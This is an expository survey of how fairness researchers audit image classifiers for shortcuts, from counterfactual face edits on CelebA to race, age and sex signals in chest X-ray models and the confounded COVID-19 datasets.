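A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) turns a list of numbers, the *latent code*, into a picture. To add a smile, researchers can train a linear classifier to recognise smiling from the latent codes, then move a code in the direction that raises the classifier's score fastest. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) show in *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* that this direction reflects correlations in the data. If most of the smiling people in the data are women, adding a smile can also make a face look more feminine.

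They prove it for a simple model in which some numbers in the code reflect the label, others reflect the attribute, and a share β of the images follows the correlation. Whenever β is above 50%, a linear classifier trained with a penalty on large weights uses both sets of numbers. If the penalty is very strong, the weight on the attribute numbers is 2β − 1 times the weight on the label numbers. With the toy dataset's β of 90%, an edit meant to add a smile would then change the gender features 0.8 times as much as the smile features.

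Zhang and colleagues also used this fault. Two directions fitted with different penalties contain different mixtures of smiling and gender, so subtracting a multiple of one from the other can cancel the smile. They edited training pictures by random amounts along the remaining direction and trained a network to give the edited versions similar representations. When 90% of the images followed the correlation, worst-group accuracy for smiling rose from 70.1% to 81.9%, and the method needed no gender labels.

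Many newer editors are *diffusion models*, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. One way to edit a photograph is to work out which noise would have produced it, change the attribute in the model's instructions and generate the picture again from the same noise. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, found that a common way of strengthening the edit causes side effects. It samples pictures in proportion to

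P(picture) · P(instructions | picture)^ω,

where a larger ω makes the picture follow the instructions more closely. The instructions describe every attribute, including those that should stay the same, so changing someone's gender can also exaggerate their smile. Giving the two kinds of attribute separate weights reduced the problem. In edits of sex on chest X-rays, a single weight raised a classifier's AUROC for the other attributes by 10.7 points, compared with 0.6 points for separate weights.

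Editors that follow written instructions have similar faults. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested six of them on CelebA and another set of celebrity photographs. The editors averaged about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. Several changed a person's hair colour when asked only for a new hairstyle. That change would ruin a test of whether hairstyle affects a hair-colour classifier.

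Unrequested changes were also more common in pictures of men, especially dark-skinned men, and of older people. If an editor's mistakes depend on the protected attribute, a classifier can appear to treat the groups differently when it is only reacting to the mistakes. Changes to skin tone raise the same concern. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) reports that three editors lightened the skin in 62–71% of 5,040 edited portraits. They did so in 72–75% of portraits of Indian and Black people, compared with 44% of portraits of White people.

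An editor may also fail to produce a rare combination. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), a method trained on CelebA had a success rate of only 1.3% when adding a beard to a woman. Minority groups are rare combinations, so an editor can fail on the images most needed to test for shortcuts.

*Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) describes a generator designed to remove the correlation. Its target is a set of images in which each sex has the same distribution of hair colours as the whole population, which is what the backdoor formula gives for do(Z = z). Starting from correlated CelebA images, the generator reduced the distance to that target by roughly 40–50%.

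### Synthetic faces and hair length

Human annotators can measure the side effects of an image-editing method, which lets researchers adjust for them. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used a GAN to make 1,000 sets of eight synthetic faces. Each set showed one face with every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. This side effect largely disappeared after the researchers adjusted each attribute's direction in the GAN's latent space to leave the linear scores for the other attributes unchanged.

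They also had five people rate every picture for each of seven attributes, including gender, skin colour, hair length and age, and for how fake it looked. The analysis used these ratings instead of the values the generator was supposed to produce. After removing children, teenagers, and unrealistic or ambiguous faces, they had 5,335 pictures.

Balakrishnan and colleagues used the experiment to re-examine a well-known result, that commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. The benchmark contains portraits of politicians from Scandinavian and African parliaments. They trained two ResNet-50 classifiers, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, and found the same pattern on the benchmark. On the synthetic faces, however, skin colour had a negligible effect after they adjusted for the other attributes. Gender, hair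 length, age, facial hair and makeup all had significant effects, and women with short hair were harder to classify than women with longer hair.

Their explanation is that the benchmark has almost no light-skinned women with short hair. A classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men will therefore make more errors on dark-skinned women, even if it ignores skin colour. The label here is gender, so comparing women only with other women already conditions on the label. This leaves the following path open:

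skin colour ← context → hair length → image → prediction.

Dark-skinned women in the benchmark were still misclassified more often, whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. The benchmark results alone suggest adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, while the results on synthetic faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

The experiment was not conclusive because the edits also changed other attributes. The generator often added beards when it lengthened men's hair, but the researchers could adjust for this because annotators had rated facial hair. It also tended to add earrings, which annotators had not rated, when it made a dark-skinned man look female. The earrings may have made dark-skinned women easier to recognise, which would hide an effect of skin colour. The researchers ran the synthetic test only on their own two classifiers,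 not on the commercial systems.

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extends the approach to face recognition. Annotators also have to judge identity there, because synthetic faces have no true identity.

### Edited photographs from CelebA

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) edited real photographs instead. They took 720 images from CelebA's test set, 180 for each of the four combinations of sex and hair colour, so they must have used every blond man in the test set. They then used a diffusion model to edit each picture with the instruction "turn the woman into a man" or the reverse.

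Five annotators judged whether each edit was correct. Their guidelines allowed changes to nine physical features, such as facial hair, jawline, brow ridge and hairline. They also allowed changes in makeup, because the editor tended to remove it when turning women into men. The rest of the face had to stay the same. Jung and colleagues kept the 230 pairs that at least three annotators had approved, and they call this dataset CelebA-CF.

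Five other annotators then checked the surviving pairs. By majority vote, the apparent sex had changed correctly in 96.52% of them. Blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in 95.98% of cases on average. This second check did not cover hair length.

The filter rejected 80% of the edits that started from a man and 57% of those that started from a woman. As a result, about two thirds of the remaining pairs start from a woman, and hard-to-edit pictures are under-represented.

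Jung and colleagues used the pairs to test ResNet-18 classifiers trained to recognise blond hair. With ordinary training, 10.26% of predictions changed when the apparent sex changed, or about 24 of the 230. They then trained a network with a *consistency penalty*, the average of

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²,

where x is a training picture, x′ is its edited version and f is the network's score before it chooses an answer. This reduced the share of changed predictions to 2.53%, or about six pairs.

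A network that hardly responds to sex can still treat men and women with the same hair colour differently. In this experiment, the equalised-odds gap, the largest difference between men and women with the same label, rose from 47.10 to 51.01 percentage points on the original CelebA test set. Anthis and Veitch proved that ignoring the attribute can be equivalent to a group criterion, but only under certain conditions, one of which is that the attribute and the other variables have no common cause.

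The rise may be due to chance, since the standard deviation over four training runs was 5.57 points for ordinary training and 1.71 for the penalty. But the penalty removed about three quarters of the changed predictions without narrowing the gap. On a second set of photographs, Labeled Faces in the Wild, with smiling as the label, the penalty cut the changed predictions from 18.06% to 9.20%, while the gap went from 7.66 to 8.74 points.

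### A third attribute

Jung and colleagues explain this with a third attribute G, which is correlated with Z but not caused by it. Their main example is hair length. If an edit changes the jawline and facial hair but not the length of the hair, a classifier that relies on hair length will give both versions the same answer. Across the test set, however, men and women of the same hair colour differ in hair length, so the classifier still treats them differently. The association comes through a path such as

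Z ← common cause → G → X → F.

This is a backdoor path that does not pass through Y, so conditioning on the label does not block it.

Their theorem concerns a classifier that ignores Z, where G is not an effect of Z but an open path connects the two. It puts a ceiling on the equalised-odds gap: the largest change in the prediction that altering G's part of the image could cause, averaged over images with the same label. The proof has three steps:

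1. The classifier ignores Z, so its prediction depends only on the parts of the image that show Y and G.
2. Among images with the same label, the part that shows Y has the same distribution for both values of Z, and it is independent of G. The two groups can therefore differ only in G.
3. Pair each image from one group with an image from the other that has the same evidence about Y. The predictions for each pair differ by at most the largest effect of G, so the average difference can't be larger either.

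A classifier that ignores both Z and G therefore satisfies equalised odds. A classifier that relies on G may still have only a small gap, because the gap also depends on how closely G follows Z. Step 2 is doubtful for hair length, since longer hair shows more of its colour. Even a classifier that used only colour might recognise blond hair more reliably on people with long hair.

Suppose that in the toy dataset G equals Z in 80% of the images in each of the four groups, and that a network records and predicts only G. Changing Z alone never changes its prediction. But among images with the same label, it predicts 1 for 80% of those with Z = 1 and 20% of those with Z = 0, a gap of 60 points. I(F;Z|Y) is 0.10 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for a network that copies Z.

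I(F;Z|Y) can therefore be above zero because of G alone, even when every label is correct. The score that Seo and colleagues reported for gender in their hair-colour classifier may come partly from hair length. Conditioning on both Y and G would block the path through G, but CelebA has no label for hair length, and there may be many other attributes like it. Jung and colleagues searched for others by training linear classifiers on the features of the network with the consistency penalty, and found that hats and fringes were also candidates.

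Whether hair length belongs to G depends on what "sex" means. Jung and colleagues define it by visible physical characteristics, which do not cause long hair. If Z is instead perceived gender, social expectations plausibly affect hair length, and a complete edit would change the hair too. The distinction is hard to apply. For example, under the guidelines, makeup may change along with sex even though it is not a physical characteristic.

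### Changing hair length

To test their explanation, Jung and colleagues selected 160 test images, 40 from each group, and painted rough strokes where hair should appear or disappear. A diffusion model turned the strokes into realistic hair or background. Editing the hair length changed 15.27% of predictions after ordinary training and 20.37% after training with the consistency penalty.

These results suggest that a network prevented from using one shortcut relies more on another, a risk that Müller and Berens warned about. The difference is only about eight images, and some predictions may have changed because less of the hair's colour was visible.

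An artificial dataset gives better evidence because the researchers controlled G completely. They grouped the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, under two labels. Gaussian noise served as Z and a change in contrast as G. Z followed the label in 80% of images, and the researchers varied how often G followed Z from 50% to 90%. The consistency penalty kept predictions stable under changes in Z at every level of association, but the equalised-odds gap grew as G and Z became more closely associated.

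### Learning from an ordinary network

The proposed remedy, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, trains a new network to imitate an existing one, the *teacher*. For each training picture x and its edited version x′, the target is the average of the teacher's two representations:

½ · [F_teacher(x) + F_teacher(x′)].

The new network has to match this target for both versions, which discourages it from using Z. Jung and colleagues use an ordinarily trained network as the teacher, because it relied less on hair length than the network with the consistency penalty. They also add the consistency penalty itself. The table compares the results on CelebA with some of their other methods:

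| Training | Average accuracy | Predictions changed with sex | Equalised-odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 |
| Ordinary, with edited images added | 95.41% | 4.65% | 44.71 |
| Consistency penalty | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 |
| Reweighting the groups | 95.16% | 5.50% | 24.21 |
| MMD penalty, with edited images added | 93.78% | 3.87% | 14.36 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 93.08% | 4.44% | 13.23 |

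Distillation gave the smallest gap, but its lead over the MMD penalty is well within the variation between runs, and it had the lowest average accuracy in the table. Reweighting reduced accuracy much less and almost halved the share of predictions that changed with sex, even though it used no edited images.

On the artificial dataset, the gap depended on the teacher, as the theorem would suggest. When the teacher changed 41.46% of its predictions in response to a change in G, the new network had a gap of 12.65 points. A teacher trained on data in which G and Z were unrelated changed only 10.81% of its predictions, and the new network's gap was 4.01 points.

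The evidence that distillation works on CelebA by reducing reliance on hair length is weaker. Distillation lowered the share of predictions that changed with hair length from 15.27% to 10.85%, a drop of less than a third, while the equalised-odds gap fell by almost three quarters. Other attributes in the role of G could account for the rest of the fall in the gap. The new network may also classify more people as blond, which would help it recognise blond men but somewhat lower its average accuracy, as could happen when Seo and colleagues refitted the last layer.

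## Audits of medical imaging models

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists have generally assumed nobody can do. The researchers trained networks on three large sets of chest X-rays, using patients' self-reported race as the label. AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, including those from other hospitals. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

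The networks might have been recognising something else correlated with race, so Gichoya and colleagues tested several candidates. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and disease labels alone reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. The networks did about as well on patients with no recorded disease as on all patients. However, AUROC was only 0.75 after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases, so disease may account for some of the signal, although balancing the data may also have left fewer training images.

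The signal had no clear location either. The networks could usually detect it from one ninth of an X-ray, and they still did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

Race may be harder to predict from other kinds of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less well and did not transfer reliably between hospitals. The paper's experiments suggest these networks inferred race from confounders, meaning other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

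Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, had shown that X-ray classifiers were more likely to label ill patients as healthy if the patients belonged to under-served groups. Gichoya and colleagues combined this result with their finding that networks can learn race from X-rays, and suggested that models appear to use race in ways that harm patients. But their experiments established no new differences in performance, and a network that can learn race when trained to do so does not necessarily use it when trained to find disease.

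### Why encoding does not settle the question

One way to check a disease classifier is to train a probe to predict race from its features. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to several feature extractors, including two that were never trained on X-rays. The table gives the AUROC for recognising each racial group in CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford.

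| Source of the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network's features predict race as well as the disease classifier's do, even though the ImageNet network cannot have learned race as a shortcut for disease. Any rich set of image features would therefore give a score of roughly 0.78. The results for sex were similar, with scores above 0.90 for both the disease classifiers and the ImageNet network.

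A classifier's last layer can also ignore information that a probe easily recovers. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers whose sum indicates disease and whose difference indicates sex. A probe could recover sex from the difference even if the disease classifier used only the sum. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a classifier uses an attribute.

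One audit trained a single network to predict disease, sex and race together. The network detected disease about as well as one trained on disease alone. Its features varied most along a direction that separated men from women. The second direction separated ill from healthy patients, and the third and fourth mainly reflected race. The three kinds of information were therefore largely separate in its features. However, this kind of inspection can miss weak links. Statistical tests on the network trained only on disease showed that its scores for pleural effusion were distributed differently in Black and White patients.

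Glocker and colleagues also re-examined the missed diagnoses. On CheXpert, their classifier wrongly gave the label "no finding" to 23% of ill Black patients and 20% of ill White patients. On MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, the figures were 25% and 19%. They then resampled the test images to give the racial groups similar ages and disease rates. The gap disappeared on CheXpert, where both groups had a rate of 20%, and shrank on MIMIC-CXR to 21% for Black patients and 20% for White patients.

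These error rates already compare patients with the same label, so a difference in how common "no finding" is cannot explain the original gap. Age is a likelier explanation. Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average, and the classifier's features grouped younger patients with healthy ones. The path would be

race ← context → age → image → prediction,

which has the same form as the path through hair length in face images.

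After resampling, the classifier still found a smaller share of pleural effusions in Black patients on CheXpert (72%) than in White patients (78%). Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the classifier used race. They point out that label errors could contribute to such a gap, and resampling can't correct those errors.

### Shortcut testing

A more direct test is to change how strongly a network encodes the attribute and see whether its errors change too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this in five steps:

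1. Add a second output to the disease classifier, to predict the attribute.
2. Set how strongly this output influences the shared features. A positive setting encourages the network to encode the attribute, and a negative one discourages it.
3. After training, measure how well a linear probe predicts the attribute.
4. Measure the *fairness gap*, the difference in error rates between groups of patients with the same label.
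5. Repeat with many settings, and check whether the gap grows with the encoding.

The researchers trained 125 networks on each dataset, using five random starts for each of 25 settings. Most experiments used age as the protected attribute. Because age is continuous, they fitted curves of the true-positive and false-positive rates against age and used the steepness of the curves to measure the gap between ages.

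Age can be a real cause of disease, so Brown and colleagues count a model's use of it as a shortcut only if that use worsens fairness without considerably improving performance.

The main task was to detect pleural effusion in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Patients with an effusion were about three years older on average than the rest. Brown and colleagues also left out some images to make a biased training set with a larger age difference and a balanced one with almost none. In the table, a positive rank correlation means that networks that encoded the attribute more strongly were less fair.

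| Task | Attribute | Difference in mean age | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | age | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | age | 11.2 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | age | close to zero | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | race | | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne | age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion results follow the strength of the correlation, as expected if the networks learned age as a shortcut. They also show that knowing a network encodes age reveals little by itself about whether its predictions depend on age. Brown and colleagues compared networks whose features predicted age equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The networks' error rates changed by about 1.6% per decade of age when they were trained on balanced data and by 47% when they were trained on biased data.

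On the CheXpert enlarged-heart task, some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate. Discouraging networks from encoding age on the biased effusion data roughly halved the gap but slightly reduced accuracy.

Acne is the case in which Brown and colleagues found no shortcut. The acne classifier encoded age strongly and missed more cases in older patients, but its fairness did not change systematically with the strength of that encoding. Older patients' acne may be harder to recognise, or there may have been too few examples of it.

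The correlations for acne and for the original effusion data are almost the same size but fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, so the contrast between the two is weaker than it looks. The p-values also depend on how many networks the researchers trained. Brown and colleagues say that the test detects shortcuts but does not measure how much they matter. It can also mislead if the settings don't produce a wide range of encoding.

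In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts by comparing the image regions that different networks rely on. They train one network to predict the attribute and a second, on data balanced for the attribute, to predict the label. For each image, they map the regions that most influence the predictions of these two networks and of the classifier under audit. A shortcut is likely if the classifier's map still resembles the attribute network's map after they remove what the balanced network's map explains.

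On CheXpert and four other datasets, weakening features from shortcut regions while strengthening those from task regions generally reduced performance gaps between groups. But two networks can attend to the same region for different reasons. The method may also work less well for race in X-rays, since Gichoya and colleagues found signals of race in almost every part of the image.

### Corrected models at other hospitals

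Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared encoding and fairness on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, using four tasks, four attributes and six training methods. Their fairness gap was the difference between two groups in how often the network missed disease. It reached 30 percentage points between age groups. Networks whose features predicted the attribute better also tended to have larger gaps:

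| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | age | 0.82 |
| No finding | sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are strong, but they don't show that encoding caused the gaps, because the networks also differed in their training settings, which could have affected both. In shortcut testing, the researchers at least varied the encoding deliberately.

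Several methods closed the gaps on new patients from the same hospital. For enlarged hearts, networks trained in the ordinary way had a 20-point gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial removal of age produced networks with almost no gap and a similar AUROC. For the "no finding" task, however, networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences between groups in calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk.

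Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on images from five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate on the original dataset were also more accurate on the others, but fairness did not carry over consistently. Over 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap on the original dataset and the gap on the others was negative in five and weakly positive in three more. It ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to at least as low as −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race.

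Moving a classifier to data from another hospital can change its error rate more for one group than for another. A "no finding" classifier trained on CheXpert had nearly equal error rates for men and women on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of ill patients it classified as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Developers usually can't see the new hospital's images when they choose a model, so Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing among networks of acceptable accuracy using only the original hospital's data. Choosing the network whose features encoded the least information about the protected attribute gave smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the original hospital. One possible reason is that a small gap can come from two opposite effects that happen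 to cancel out at one hospital, and these effects are smaller in a network that encodes little about the attribute.

Yang and colleagues tested adversarial removal with and without conditioning on the label, and the version without conditioning had the smallest gaps elsewhere of any method they tested. The causal argument for conditioning would suggest smaller gaps with conditioning, but that argument is about preserving correct predictions, and a method can reduce gaps by making predictions worse for the better-served group.

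### Removing one attribute at a time

The experiments so far compare networks with different features. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead kept the features fixed and removed one attribute from them at a time. They used 230,697 chest X-rays of 60,518 patients in MIMIC-CXR. The 24 attributes were age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 diagnoses from patients' records, such as heart failure and diabetes. The labels were ten findings from radiologists' reports, such as an enlarged heart or pneumonia.

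The main analysis covers six feature extractors, none of which had trained on this hospital's images. For every combination of extractor, attribute and finding, 1,440 in all, Kim and colleagues took four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the finding from the features, and record its AUROC.
2. Predict each feature from the attribute with a linear model.
3. Subtract these predictions from the features, which removes the attribute's linear trace.
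4. Train a new linear classifier on what remains, and record how far the AUROC falls.

They call the fall in AUROC the *dependence* on the attribute. It had little to do with how well a probe could read the attribute from the original features:

| Attribute | AUROC for predicting it | Average fall after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
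| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read and among the least useful for predicting the findings. Race ranked 14th of the 24 attributes by dependence. Heart failure had the largest effect, though it was harder to read than sex or race. Age was fairly easy to read and also mattered, with an average fall of 0.012.

Dependence was much more closely related to how strongly the attribute and the finding are associated. Kim and colleagues measured the association with the *odds ratio*, the odds of the finding among patients with the attribute divided by the odds among those without it. The absolute value of its logarithm explained 50.6% of the variation in dependence across the 1,440 combinations. In the 1,320 combinations where the attribute had two values, adding encoding strength explained only another 0.6 percentage points. All six extractors ranked the attributes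 in almost the same order, although they ranged from networks trained on everyday photographs to one trained on X-rays.

Subtracting an attribute's linear trace also removes part of any finding associated with the attribute, as happened with LEACE in the chest-tube test, so this pattern does not show that the classifiers recognised heart failure and used it as a clue. Suppose that a representation in the toy dataset is a single number, the correct label plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. This representation ignores the attribute, and its AUROC for the label is 0.92. Subtracting the average for each attribute group lowers the AUROC to 0.67 because the attribute is correlated with the label. If the two were unrelated, the same subtraction would not lower the AUROC.

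A large fall is ambiguous because heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid to build up, so removing its trace also removes signs of the findings that the classifier should detect. Kim and colleagues describe dependence as an association and say it does not establish that the classifier causally relies on the attribute itself.

The negligible fall for sex means that linear information about sex barely helped predict these findings. The result for race is harder to interpret because it is an average over ten findings, and the association with race was concentrated in a few of them.

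### Fairness gaps after removal

When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together, the average AUROC fell by 0.026, but the performance gaps between the sexes and between age groups stayed almost the same.

The difference in AUROC between the best and worst of four racial groups averaged 0.071 across the six main extractors before race was removed and 0.070 afterwards. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation increased it to 0.079.

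Part of this race gap may be noise. The gap is the best group's score minus the worst group's, so random variation alone makes it positive, especially when some groups are small. When AUROC was averaged over findings, the four groups differed by only 0.015. Kim and colleagues suggest that group differences in how common the findings are and how they appear explain more of the gap than any direct use of race.

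Kim and colleagues also tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with written reports. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which used CheXzero as its main example, found larger gaps in missed diagnoses for the model than for radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. A linear probe identified Black patients from the model's features with an AUROC of 0.78, while radiologists identified race little better than chance. Yang, Liu and colleagues proposed that this encoding of race could explain the gaps. But when Kim and colleagues removed race from CheXzero's features, its AUROC for the findings fell by only 0.0013, although the race gap was 0.059. CheXzero had trained on images from the same hospital, so this is not an independent test.

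### Limits of linear removal

After the linear trace was removed, a small nonlinear network could still predict sex from the edited features with an AUROC of 0.97, and race with 0.91. Kim and colleagues tried a nonlinear form of removal on five attributes and found the same ranking, with sex and race having the smallest effects. But the results do not rule out that a nonlinear classifier could use the remaining information.

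The feature extractors were also frozen, so only the last layer could learn a shortcut from the correlation in the data. Brown and colleagues trained the feature extractors too, which may be one reason they found stronger signs that models used the protected attribute.

All the main results come from one hospital, where many of the patients were in intensive care or the emergency department. A program extracted the findings from radiologists' reports, and a diagnosis counted even if doctors recorded it after the X-ray. Kim and colleagues confirmed in images from Stanford that the effect of race was small, but they could not check the heart failure results because those images had no linked diagnosis records. Even within the original hospital, when they fitted the relationship between odds ratio and effect size to nine findings and applied it to the tenth, it predicted worse than a constant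 guess for four of the ten findings.

### Patients with the same diagnosis

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *SHORTKIT-ML*. They define the risk of a shortcut as I(F;Z|Y) > 0, the same quantity Seo and colleagues use, and combine many methods for detecting it. Thirteen of these methods need only the features and the labels. Cajas and colleagues applied them to about 2,000 images from CheXpert and 1,500 from MIMIC-CXR, including groups of patients who all had the same diagnosis.

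Three of the 13 detectors can't provide evidence, because they also reported a shortcut in every artificial dataset without one. The table gives the average number of detectors that found demographic information among patients with the same diagnosis, with and without those three.

| Dataset and attribute | All 13 detectors | Without the three |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, sex | 6.6 | 3.6 of 10 |
| CheXpert, race | 6.3 | 3.3 of 10 |
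| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 7.0 | 4.0 of 10 |

Cajas and colleagues call the adjusted agreement moderate, but it may still be too high, because a fourth detector also gave false alarms every time when the features had 512 dimensions, and at least one of the X-ray representations had 768. Results for the groups of healthy patients were also mixed. On CheXpert, the only detector that found sex among them was one of the three unreliable ones. On MIMIC-CXR, three of the other ten detectors found it.

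Their linear probes detected sex but not race, which they take as a sign that networks encode race less linearly. Small samples seem a more likely explanation, since linear probes predicted race well in the much larger studies by Glocker and by Kim. The MIMIC-CXR analysis also combined all non-White patients into one group, which would make race harder to detect.

Despite these problems, the conclusion that features carry information about sex within a diagnosis is plausible, because male and female chests differ with or without pneumonia. This information reaches the features by the direct path, so conditioning on the diagnosis does not remove it. The conclusion does not conflict with the results of Kim and colleagues, who could also predict sex from the features. Their removal test shows that a linear classifier gains almost nothing from this information when predicting the findings.

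Cajas and colleagues themselves say that finding an attribute in the features does not prove that a model relies on it.

### COVID-19 models and X-rays of children

All these audits need patients who don't fit the correlation, and some datasets have almost none. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) systematically reviews the many classifiers that researchers built early in the pandemic to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Some developers took their COVID-19 images from adults and their control images from a collection of X-rays of young children, so age predicted the label almost perfectly.

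Age is easy to see in a chest X-ray. *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* explains that the respiratory system usually keeps maturing until about age 20 in women and 25 in men. In old age, the chest wall muscles thin, which makes the chest look more transparent.

A classifier that only distinguished adults from children would score almost perfectly on new images from the same two collections, but in a hospital for adults it would label every patient as having COVID-19.

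If every COVID-19 image shows an adult and every control image shows a child, I(F;Z|Y) is zero for any network, as in the toy dataset at 100% correlation. Auditors also cannot compare error rates between age groups with the same label, because each label has only one age group. No selection of these images breaks the link between age and disease, so Brown and colleagues' balanced training set would be impossible to build. Subtracting the average features of each age group would also remove the average difference between infected and healthy patients, whether the network had learned age or disease.

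The developers would need X-rays of adults without COVID-19, preferably from the same hospitals and machines as the COVID-19 images. If the two collections came from different hospitals, a classifier could also have told them apart by the scanner or by how staff positioned patients, and adding X-rays of healthy adults from a third hospital would not remove that shortcut.
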